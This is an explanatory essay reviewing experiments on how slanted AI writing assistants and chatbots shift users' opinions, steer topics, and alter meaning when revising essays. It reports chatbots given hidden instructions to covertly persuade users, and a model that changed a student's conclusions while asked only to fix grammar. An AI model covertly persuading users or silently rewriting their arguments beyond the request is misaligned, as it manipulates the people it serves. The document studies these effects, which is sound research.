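| Opposite side | 72% | 52% | 20% |

Even among participants who disagreed with the model, only 30% denied that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, while 18% were undecided. Two-thirds of those who disagreed with the model agreed that it was knowledgeable and had expertise. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of both the model's opinion and its influence.

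The evidence about the opinion is the stronger of the two, because the suggestions were one-sided for everyone. The wording makes it somewhat less clear, because it combined "balanced" with "reasonable", and a participant who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no way to say so.

It is harder to show that people were influenced without knowing it. If the survey shift came from one person in ten changing her answer, most of the people who said the assistant hadn't changed their thinking were right, at least about their overall opinion. A comparison between groups can't identify which people were influenced unknowingly.

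The division into rows is also unreliable. Participants reported their earlier opinions at the end of the study, and the assistant had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of their standard deviation. A participant who adopted the view the assistant promoted and then remembered always having held it would appear in the top row. This could partly explain why people in that row seem to have accepted more of the assistant's text, since accepting it may have changed some of their opinions.

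### Latent persuasion and its reach

Jakesch and colleagues call the effect *latent persuasion*. A language model produces some views more often than others, which makes those views easier to express and shifts its users' opinions. This differs from ordinary persuasion, in which someone composes a message to convince a particular audience. The researchers compare it to a nudge, such as putting one option first on a list. But anyone can see the order of a list, while a model's leanings may be invisible even to the people who built it and may differ between products and topics. What users write with the model then reaches people who never used it.

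The experiment tested only part of this idea. Researchers deliberately wrote the slant into two instructions, and they did not measure how the posts affected readers. The results show that a one-sided assistant can influence its users, but not whether the assistants people actually use are one-sided enough to do so. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* found that models from several popular families push texts on contested topics in a particular direction when asked to edit them, so unintended slants exist. They may be much weaker than the slant of an assistant that takes one side in 86% of its sentences.

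The choice of topic probably helped too. Opinion in the control group was split almost evenly between "yes", "no" and "neutral", which left room for views to shift. People may be harder to sway on abortion or their choice of party. A 2026 follow-up on other social issues found that suggestions can nudge the views even of people who ignore them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

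Jakesch and colleagues also note that their result might be too low because each participant used the assistant only once, whereas people use real ones repeatedly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated exposure to a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. Four in ten users never encountered the subject. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

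This counts against assuming that small shifts simply add up. It doesn't settle whether they do in co-writing, because a passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker exposure than a suggestion at every pause in a post about the issue itself. Someone who often writes about politics with a slanted assistant would see its opinion far more regularly than those chatbot users did, while someone who uses it for work emails might never see it.

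GPT-3 is also an old model, and newer ones might be more persuasive. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues, using 2026 models, covered nearly the same topic. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to be balanced. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 and 0.19 that GPT-3 produced through autocomplete. The designs differ too much to compare the models properly, and the researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance. The effect had fallen to 0.10 after three weeks and had practically vanished after nine.

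In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants within minutes of the writing task and didn't measure their opinions again, so the results can't show whether the shift in opinion lasted beyond that day. The researchers thought it was probably temporary. They later wrote to the participants to explain what they had done, and 1,469 people completed this debriefing.

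## Whether warnings help and whether the shift lasts

Members of the team behind the 2023 experiment later tested whether opinions also shift on more divisive questions, and whether it helps to tell writers that their assistant is slanted. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two online experiments with 2,582 people.

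In the first experiment, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second used an autocomplete assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that offered suggestions of about 24 words in favor of testing. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without an assistant. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose.

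The survey used a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes". On average, people with the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its side than people who wrote without help. This could mean half the writers moved one step, or one in eight moved all the way from 1 to 5. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than autocomplete.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a writer typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

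Williams-Ceci and colleagues had recorded these participants' opinions weeks beforehand, so they didn't have to rely on later recollections as the 2023 experiment did. Writers who used the assistant moved from those opinions towards its side, while the control group didn't move. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports the effect across all the topics. These included the death penalty, on which many Americans have firm views, so the 2023 result probably didn't depend on choosing a question on which people are easily swayed.

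Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

### Writers who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with autocomplete never accepted a suggestion, but their opinions still shifted. Measured by keystroke logs, the AI share of their essays would be zero. If the suggestions changed their opinions, a model can influence writers without supplying any of their text.

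The evidence for this is weaker than that for the overall shift. Random assignment made the whole autocomplete group comparable with the control group, but the 30% selected themselves. They should be compared with the people in the control group who would have ignored suggestions, but nobody can identify those people. People who already liked standardized tests may have had their own arguments ready and needed no help. In that case, the 30% would have scored above the control group's average even if the assistant had no effect on them.

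Selection could also hide an effect. In the 2023 experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant wrote more of their sentences unaided, so those who accept none of its suggestions may start out further from its side. The overall average shift can't show whether these writers moved too. If it was 0.45 points, the other 70% of writers could plausibly account for all of it by moving an average of 0.64 points.

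The second experiment is more convincing on this point because the researchers knew each person's initial views. Scientific American reports that people who used none of the suggested text also shifted. These people may have differed from other participants in how readily they change their minds, but the control group as a whole did not shift. The finding is probably right, though unlike the main result, it is not backed by random assignment.

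Someone who accepted no suggestions may still have used ideas from them. If the writer of the letter about free buses had read the suggestion about traffic and typed the argument in her own words instead of pressing tab, she would count among the 30% who accepted none.

### Warnings before and after

The researchers warned some participants in the second experiment about the assistant before they wrote, and debriefed others immediately afterwards by explaining its bias. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warning to work because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

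Warnings help against chatbots instructed to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a model told to change their views. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasize one side of an issue. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this by 48%, and also telling people which side the model would take made no detectable further difference.

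Warning people that a model was biased against their party made it less persuasive but did not eliminate its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a model that argued against it. Without the warning, participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less.

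In the transcripts, people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which may explain why a warning might help in a chat and fail in an essay. A suspicious person in a chat can object in their next message, but a suspicious writer can only decline the suggestion, usually after reading it, and is also busy with her own sentence. This is only a plausible explanation, because DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't study autocomplete.

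The warning's wording may also matter. Naaman describes the warning as telling people that the AI was biased, while Science News compares it to the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A notice about mistakes gives a writer no reason to distrust an argument that is accurate but one-sided.

The contrast with chatbots could also be smaller than it looks. If we assume that the 1,097 participants were split evenly into four groups, that the unwarned writers shifted by 0.45 points and that opinions had a standard deviation of 1.2, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.2 points between two groups. Adjusting for earlier opinions would reduce that margin, but a warning that removed 28% of the shift, or 0.13 points, could still have gone undetected, though one that removed half would have been easier to detect.

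People may change their minds even when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than a separate group rated a chatbot that discussed an apolitical topic. The openly persuasive chatbot was still by far the more effective of the two persuasive chatbots in the experiment.

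Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the autocomplete experiments, wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion as the writer reads it. Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the original idea is his. If the letter writer had done this, she would have written down her neighbour's clinic appointments before the assistant mentioned traffic. The experiments did not test either remedy.

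### Why the assistant might change a writer's mind

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the psychological mechanism. At least five mechanisms are possible, and they suggest different remedies.

The simplest explanation is *new information*. The assistant may have offered arguments that the writers hadn't considered and that some found convincing. But the static-list group also read the model's arguments, though not as suggestions. If the arguments alone were responsible, the list should have had as much effect as autocomplete, and it didn't.

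But a list is easy to skim, while a suggestion appears just as the writer has stopped typing, perhaps because she needs a reason. The same argument could have received much more attention as a suggestion. So the comparison is evidence against information being the whole explanation, but information may still be part of it. Interacting with an AI doesn't necessarily make its arguments more persuasive, either. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages designed to make people think through an issue interactively were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

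The static list can't distinguish between the other four explanations, because none of them depends on the arguments alone.

*Social pressure* could cause the shift if a writer treats the assistant as a partner she would rather not contradict, or as a guide to what other people think. A warning that the assistant is biased should make its approval matter less to her, so the warning's failure is some evidence against this explanation.

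*Self-perception* is the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour, especially when their inner sense of what they think is weak. A writer who has just produced an essay favouring standardized tests may conclude that she approves of them.

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel after saying something they don't believe, which they can relieve by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who received $1 later rated the tasks 1.35, those who received $20 rated them −0.05, and those who hadn't had to praise them rated them −0.45. According to the theory, $20 was reason enough to lie, but the students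 paid $1 had to persuade themselves that they had meant what they said.

Each group had only 20 students, and a much larger test gives the theory less support. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* covers 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view differed in attitude afterwards from people who wrote a neutral one. According to the theory, the change should be larger when people feel free to refuse, because they then have no outside excuse for what they wrote, but the researchers found no significant difference. One-sided writing seems to change attitudes, but perhaps not because of dissonance.

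The failed debriefing is hard to explain with either self-perception or dissonance theory. Learning that a biased assistant had steered the essay should give the writer an excuse, much as the $20 did, and make the essay a poorer guide to her real opinion. Supporters of either theory could reply that she still felt responsible because she chose which suggestions to accept. Greenwald (1975), in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, argues that both theories are flexible enough to fit almost any result about attitudes, so experiments of this kind can't be used to decide between them.

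*Biased scanning* is the idea that someone who writes for one side searches her memory for points in its favour, and then recalls those points when she gives her opinion in a survey. This explanation fits the failed debriefing better, because learning where an argument came from doesn't erase it or supply the arguments the writer never considered. It could also explain a shift in people who accepted no suggestions, since reading one may be enough to direct the search.

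An older experiment shows that opinions can shift before any writing begins. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969), students learned that they would have to write in favour of either general or specialized college education. They judged arguments from both sides and gave their opinions, but never wrote the essays. Among the 50 students in the main experiment, those assigned to specialized education averaged 12.0 on a 0–20 scale, where higher scores favoured specialized education, and those assigned to general education averaged 9.4. Greenwald's explanation was that students who expected to defend the opposing side stopped dismissing its arguments. However, these students were assigned a side, whereas writers with an autocomplete assistant could argue whatever they liked.

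If searching for arguments is what changes writers' opinions, those who take the most text from the assistant may not be the ones it influences most. Festinger and Carlsmith describe two earlier studies in which people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinions more than people who read out a prepared one. Accepting a suggestion is closer to reading a prepared speech. A writer who rejects the wording but spends ten minutes developing the idea is improvising, and might end up more convinced than one who accepts the text.

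### How long the shift lasts

The autocomplete experiments measured only short-term effects, so the evidence on duration comes mostly from chatbots. The longest test is a field experiment by Velez and colleagues on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It compared eight weeks of covert arguments with a single openly persuasive conversation. Its 3,160 participants were registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

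To illustrate the results, Velez and colleagues treated a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a ballot proposal, counting neutral answers as votes against. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Part of that gap may come from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, whereas a user's last covert argument might have come weeks before the survey. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic in the final day, 0.06 among those with an opening in the final week, and 0.03 overall. This pattern suggests fading, but people's own use of the chatbot determined which group they were in, so other differences between the groups could explain it.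 Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because of the small covert effect, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted.

In Velez and colleagues' earlier social media test, the overall effect faded over nine weeks, but the effect on one belief was more persistent. Users of the favourable chatbot were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and that difference was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks after the first measurement. People may forget which way a conversation pushed them but retain an impression of the facts. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found a lasting effect on confidence, with conversations with AI making people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

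These results bear only partly on co-writing. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, usually while the user was asking about something else, and its remarks about it had a median length of 54 words per conversation. The user didn't have to write anything about basic income. Self-perception, dissonance and biased scanning all depend on a person expressing or preparing a position, so the field experiment hardly triggered them.

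The effect of co-writing might last longer than that of a chat. Greenwald's 1969 paper cites two studies in which opinion changes persisted better when people had argued the position themselves than when they had received someone else's message. It is unknown whether this also holds for arguments that a writer and a model produce together. Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people weeks before they wrote, and a similar survey weeks afterwards would help answer the question.

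## Interviews over session replays: how suggestions steer ideas

The experiments on attitudes questioned writers after they had finished, so they couldn't show what writers were thinking when a suggestion appeared. To find out, researchers ask writers to describe their thoughts as they write or afterwards.

In a *think-aloud study*, writers say what they are thinking as they write. The researcher hears the thoughts while they are fresh, but talking can disturb the writing. Ransdell (1995), in *Generating Thinking-Aloud Protocols*, had college students write a letter to a close friend under three conditions: silently, while thinking aloud, and silently before commenting on a replay. Thinking aloud slowed the students down, but it didn't reliably change how much they wrote or how complex their sentences were. Yang, Hu and Zhang (2014), in *Reactivity of concurrent verbal reporting in second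 language writing*, tested 95 Chinese learners of English. Thinking aloud made the learners' essays less fluent, and also having to justify their choices slowed their writing.

Talking is probably a bigger problem in autocomplete studies because the assistant responds to pauses. A writer who stops typing to speak may get suggestions she would not otherwise have seen.

In the retrospective version, the writer works in silence and describes her thoughts later, usually while watching a replay of the session. This avoids interrupting her writing but relies on her memory. The replay shows what was on the screen and when, but not what she was thinking, and she may fill that gap with whatever now seems likely.

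Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, used both methods with 14 students and recent graduates in India. Each wrote two film reviews, the first unaided and the second with an assistant that ran on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, fine-tuned on either favourable or hostile reviews. In a pilot, writers kept forgetting to think aloud, and when reminded, they stopped writing to explain themselves, so the researchers asked people simply to talk to themselves. Afterwards, each writer watched a silent video of the session and explained it. If writers had forgotten a thought or contradicted what they had said earlier, the researchers played them the audio.

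One writer had typed "The protagonists" when the assistant suggested "were different from each other". The writer named the two characters and described their differences at length, but said while watching the replay that the plan had been to describe them generally. Another writer rejected a suggestion that praised a film's writing, but kept its topic and wrote that the writing was weird. A keystroke log would record that opinion as entirely the writer's own, which it was, but the idea of discussing the film's writing came from the assistant.

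Writers sometimes replaced their own wording with the assistant's, but the researchers never saw anyone abandon an idea they already had for a suggested one. The people who took ideas from suggestions were mostly still looking for something to say.

### Reacting to a suggestion

Advait Bhat, who led the film-review study, later returned to the question with other co-authors in *Reactive Writers*, this time relying on the replay without having writers think aloud. They recruited 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticized it, as in the 2023 experiment. Immediately after finishing, each writer joined a video call. The interviewer used a tool to replay the session from its log, including the cursor and every suggestion, and paused at key moments to ask what the writer had been thinking or planning to write.

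Bhat and colleagues use these interviews to describe three stages. In the first, *attention capture*, the writer pauses to think, a suggestion appears within about two seconds, and she starts reading it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant recalled. The same person, a trained writer, began typing fast so that the assistant couldn't interrupt.

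The second stage is *agreement-governed inclusion*, in which the writer asks whether she agrees with the suggestion and usually keeps it if she does. Some people even accepted anything that didn't contradict what they were going to say. Several admired the prose, and some took it as a sign of expertise. Two said that after a few good suggestions they began pressing tab before reading to the end. People also rejected suggestions when they found them too negative, had no experience of what was described, or wanted to make the point in their own way.

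In the third stage, *post-hoc personalization*, writers make the accepted text their own. One participant accepted "overall, social media is good for society", then deleted "overall" because they weren't sure that the good outweighed the bad. They then drew on personal experience to explain why the accepted text was right. Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote. Two participants whose assistants suggested opposing views wrote rebuttals, and so ended up discussing the assistants' topics.

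Bhat and colleagues call the whole pattern *reactive writing*. The writer starts by judging an idea someone else has given her, then uses her own memories to support or answer it. In older accounts of writing, she searches her memory first.

The logs of the 2023 experiment fit the first stage. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of the average 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that they would have been on screen for only 72 seconds in the control group, which had no assistant. They infer that people spent at least the extra 40 seconds or so evaluating the suggestions.

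The interviews are less secure evidence for where a particular idea came from. The interviewer told participants that they needn't justify any decision, but the sample questions include why they accepted a suggestion. Another sample question has participants compare a suggestion with the sentence they wrote next and say whether the suggestion inspired it. Someone who has just watched the two appear in succession could easily see a connection that wasn't there. No one recorded the writers' thoughts during the session, so there was no audio to check when a memory seemed doubtful.

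### Tracing topics through 1,291 sessions

Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, so Bhat and colleagues looked for signs of it in the older logs. They removed damaged and incomplete records and sessions with extreme writing or pause times, which left 1,291 of the original 1,506 sessions: 462 without an assistant, 423 with the favourable one and 406 with the critical one. The cleaning removed 9% of the control group but 17% of each assisted group. This is a slight worry because an assistant affects how long people pause, so the remaining groups may be less alike than random assignment made them.

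To identify topics, the researchers then divided each assisted session into bursts of writing between pauses and collected the suggestion that followed each pause. For the control group, they used the sentences of the finished posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed up to three topics for each sentence in 30% of the writing and suggestions. A clustering program sorted the several thousand proposals into 40 groups, which two researchers merged and split until they had 20 topics. For instance, "anxiety" and "depression" became "mental health".

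Finally, a newer model, GPT-4o, divided each burst wherever the topic changed and labelled the pieces. A sentence about lonely teenagers who also face bullying would count towards two topics, while "social media is good for society" would count towards none. The researchers discarded text without a topic, after checking a sample by hand and estimating that this lost meaningful topics in only 4.7% of the data. They also read samples of the labels to see whether they were plausible, but did not report how often GPT-4o agreed with a human labeller.

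The critical assistant often suggested text about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while the favourable one often suggested text about news, learning and connections around the world. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of what its users wrote. When Bhat and colleagues counted only the words those users had typed themselves, the figure was 7.5%.

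To measure the relationship across all topics, they used regression, which estimates how much one quantity tends to change when another does. They did this once for the whole text and once for the part the writer typed:

| Relationship between suggestions and writing | Whole text | Typed by the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text when its share of suggestions rises by 10 percentage points | 6.4 points | 2.4 points |
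| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic at all after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times higher | 1.65 times higher |

If a writer would otherwise have a 20% chance of mentioning a topic, the odds in the last row correspond to a 50% chance that it appears anywhere in her post and a 29% chance that she types something about it herself.

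The right-hand column is more interesting, since accepting sentences about addiction naturally makes a post more about addiction. Writers themselves typed 1.95 of the 4.43 extra words associated with each suggestion, or 44%. If the suggestion prompted those words, a count of accepted text misses nearly half of what it added to the post.

### Whether the topic came from the writer or the model

The suggestion may not have prompted the self-typed words, because an autocomplete assistant continues what the writer has just typed. Suppose the letter about free buses had begun, "The roads into town are jammed every morning." The assistant suggests something about congestion. The writer ignores it and types two more sentences about traffic, pausing after each, and gets two more suggestions about traffic. The regression data now include three suggestions and about thirty self-typed words on the topic,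 although the writer introduced the topic and took nothing from the suggestions.

This would happen to anyone who writes at length about one thing, since more sentences mean more pauses and therefore more suggestions. The 1.95 words would be above zero even if every writer had ignored the assistant. The error range, 1.79 to 2.11, is narrow but accounts only for chance.

We know that GPT-3 did follow the writers to some extent, despite the hidden instructions that Jakesch and colleagues gave it.

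Because people were randomly assigned an assistant, their own interests can't easily explain why one group wrote more about addiction and another more about connections around the world. The assistants changed what the finished posts were about. But those posts include the sentences people accepted from the assistants, so it's still unclear whether the assistants also influenced the rest of the text.

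In the first row of the table, the result for self-typed words is based on 40 points, one for each topic in each assisted group. Some topics are popular anyway. Both assistants brought up friends and family, which many people would have written about without prompting, and this produces a match without any influence. A cleaner test would compare the topics of the self-typed text alone between people with the favourable assistant and people with the critical one. Bhat and colleagues don't report such a test.

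The researchers could also have used the control group as a check. They had already worked out when suggestions would have appeared to these writers, so they would only have needed to generate a suggestion at each of those pauses in the logs. Because the writers never saw these suggestions, any match with what they wrote next would have to come from the model predicting their text. The researchers could then have compared that match with the one in the assisted groups.

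Bhat and colleagues do take some precautions. They separate typed from accepted words, show the control group's topics for comparison, call the quantitative results exploratory and say that their work is "not strictly causal". Their limitations section discusses the assistants' strong slant, the frequent suggestions and the narrow range of participants, but not the possibility that the writer's own text was steering the suggestions. They also write that the assistant substantially shaped the topics and ideas people wrote about. Their evidence supports this well for the posts as a whole, but much less for the words people typed.

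The interviews help fill this gap. One participant had intended to write mainly about the benefits of social media and ended up discussing fake news, mental health and harassment. Another said they would never have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. If these accounts are even roughly right, some topics passed from the model to the writer, though we don't know how many of the 1.95 words this explains.

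A smaller experiment avoids the problem by fixing the suggestion in advance. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Vitor Welzel and Nicholas Vincent had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and complete two writing tasks about it, one with a suggestion and one without. Everyone who got a suggestion for a given task saw the same text, whatever they had typed, so any extra resemblance between their writing and the suggestion must have come from seeing it.

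In one task, people judged whether a character was wise to keep an appointment made twenty years earlier, and the suggestion was a complete answer. When participants had seen the suggestion, 12.8% of the distinct words in their answer and the suggestion combined appeared in both, compared with 10.4% when they hadn't. Sentence structure and sentiment also moved closer to the suggestion. Similarity in meaning rose too, but not by a statistically significant amount. So people absorb material from a suggestion, though this experiment shows it more clearly for wording than for ideas.

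### Feeling in control

Most of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control of their writing. One saw in the replay that their post had moved away from its original neutral position but didn't mind, saying, "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another cited having rejected some of the assistant's suggestions as evidence that it had no influence.

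Nothing in the logs contradicts them. A writer can reject, edit or delete every suggestion she sees, but she doesn't choose which ones appear. The participant who had meant to write about the benefits of social media accepted criticisms of it because they seemed true. An assistant that favoured social media could have offered the same person equally true points on the other side. Bhat and colleagues compare this to *agenda-setting*, the theory that news media have more power over which issues people think about than over what people think.

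The 19 interviewees and the 1,291 writers are different people, and the topic analysis covers only the writers, so it is not evidence that the interviewees were steered without knowing it. Its results are averages, so we can't tell from them which writers would have chosen the same topics alone.

Writers' own accounts are the only direct evidence of how they reacted to a suggestion. A log records that a writer rejected it, but not that she found it too harsh or that it made her want to argue. Her account of where an idea came from is most convincing when the log shows that the suggestion came first and she was recorded describing a different plan beforehand. The film-review study could sometimes check this, but *Reactive Writers* could not. A writer's denial that she was influenced is weaker evidence, because she may not have noticed the influence. When she says she would never have thought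 of an idea by herself, she is guessing what would have happened without the suggestions.

Self-reports and text comparisons can also give opposite results. In the second task of Welzel and Vincent's experiment, people rewrote the story's ending from another character's point of view, and the suggestion was a bare outline. Of the 23 people who got the outline, 22 said they had used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who got the complete answer in the first task. Yet the complete answer increased resemblance to the suggestion much more than the outline did. The resemblance measures may have missed the outline's effect, since a scene can follow a plan without sharing its words. People may also be more willing to admit to using an outline than a finished answer.

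Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as the writer types, how closely her draft resembles the AI text she has consulted. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One tried to keep the bars low, and another decided she had room to rely on the AI more. With only four participants, the study shows little more than that the same reading can lead writers to opposite decisions.

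People's memory of how they produced their work gets worse with time, especially when they shared the work with a model. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each one. Participants did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they were asked how they had produced each idea and sentence.

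People had the most trouble identifying an idea's source when they had used the chatbot for only one of the two steps, finding the idea or writing the sentence. Compared with solutions they had produced alone, the odds of naming the source correctly were 95% lower when they had found the idea with the chatbot and written the sentence themselves, and 86% lower when the idea was their own and the chatbot had helped with the sentence. If people were right 90% of the time about their unaided work (an invented figure), a 95% drop in the odds would mean they were right 31% of the time. The odds fell less when they had used the chatbot for both steps, perhaps because there was only one source to remember. People also overestimated how well they had done.

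Bhat and colleagues started their interviews as soon as participants finished writing, which avoided a week of forgetting. If a publisher asks an author about her use of AI months after she finished a chapter, she has to rely on the kind of memory that Zindulka and colleagues tested, usually without a replay.

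## What happens to an essay's meaning when a model revises it

A writer can read an autocomplete suggestion of a sentence or two and refuse it. When she asks a model to revise an essay, she gets back a whole new text, with any change to her argument mixed in with dozens of grammar corrections. To judge how the model changed her meaning, we have to compare its revision with how she would have revised the essay herself. One collection of essays from 2021 makes this comparison possible.

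### The same drafts revised by students and by models

The collection, ArgRewrite, holds 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from an expert and then revised it, all before ChatGPT existed. In March 2026, a team of researchers published a study in which they gave the same first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models worked both with and without the expert's comments, under five instructions:

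| The researchers' name for it | What they asked the model to do |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth |

The name "minimal" is misleading, since having to rewrite an essay gives a model no reason to keep most of the text. Only the grammar instruction tests light editing.

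The researchers measured the change in meaning with embeddings, the lists of numbers that EditLens also uses to compare texts. They reduced each list to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of texts differs most. Each draft can then be plotted as a point, and each revision as an arrow from the old draft to the new one. This arrow is the *embedding shift*. Its length shows how much the essay changed, and its direction shows the kind of change.

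The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way. The researchers interpret this as a loss of diversity, with initially different essays becoming more alike. The essays probably did become more alike, but embeddings respond to style as well as content. Van Nuenen's rewritten stories also all moved in the same stylistic direction without becoming the same story. Parallel arrows alone therefore can't show that the essays ended up making the same claims.

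The arrows also depended heavily on the instruction. With one embedding model, revising for grammar moved the essays by an average of 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini, while the same models' "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. These distances have no natural unit, so only the comparison matters. With another embedding model, the grammar instruction alone moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013, but adding the expert's comments raised this to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The comments were meant to help the students improve their essays, so the models may have acted on them instead of only correcting grammar.

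A writer who gives a model only her essay and a request for grammar corrections will usually get back an essay close to the one she sent. The researchers conclude that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, but the average change in their own data seems milder than that.

### Counting the words that changed

The researchers also compared the wording directly, using *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. This measures how differently two texts distribute their words:

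JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂(*P*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂(*Q*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)),

where *P*(*w*) is the share of the first text's words that are *w*, *Q*(*w*) is the same share in the second text, and *M*(*w*) is the average of the two. The result is 0 if both texts use the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

The divergence between "Buses should be free" and "Buses should be costly" is 0.25. The three shared words contribute nothing, because each makes up a quarter of both sentences. "Free" makes up a quarter of the first sentence and none of the second, so its average share is an eighth, and it contributes ½ × ¼ × log₂ 2, or 0.125. "Costly" contributes the same amount. "Fares ought to go" makes nearly the same demand as "Buses should be free", but the divergence between them is 1 because they share no words.

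When students revised their own essays, the divergence was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 with the general instruction and the expert's comments. GPT-5-mini reached nearly three times the human level, with many essays above 0.7. The "minimal" rewrites averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 with the comments, so Claude Haiku replaced more words under the supposedly lighter instruction than under the general one. (The researchers' charts label these figures "distance", a word often used for the square root of the divergence. If they plotted the square root, the divergences themselves are smaller, but the order is the same.)

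Some of the words the models replaced were the writers' references to themselves. With the general instruction, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. A letter in favour of free buses, revised the same way, might still support them, but it would be more likely to mention "low-income residents" than "my neighbour".

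### Two essays whose conclusions changed

Averages can't show what happened to a particular argument, so it's worth following two of the essays from draft to revision.

In the closing paragraph of an essay, one student argued that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The student cited tests of the cars in several states as proof of the danger, and wanted time and energy to go into better ordinary cars and better-educated drivers. The student left this paragraph unchanged when revising the essay. GPT-5-mini, given the grammar instruction, made several changes that corrected no grammatical errors. It made the cars only "likely" to be a hindrance, and only "in the near term". It also had the student recommend "cautious, well-regulated testing", and added most of a paragraph about how human drivers handle sudden obstacles.

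Another student opened with a car crash in which friends on their way to a birthday party skidded on a windy, slippery road and hit a tree. In the draft, the student weighed both sides and ended by saying that they were wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. When revising, the student opposed the cars more firmly, arguing that society shouldn't popularize them because they would destroy jobs and make people less attentive. GPT-5-mini's general revision instead supported "continued development and careful integration", though it kept the refusal to buy one. It also attributed the crash partly to impaired judgment and a lapse of attention, which the student had not said about these friends.

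The second essay is a reason to read the arrows with caution. The student changed the argument too, arguably by as much as the model did, but the student's change is a revision rather than a distortion because the student decided on it.

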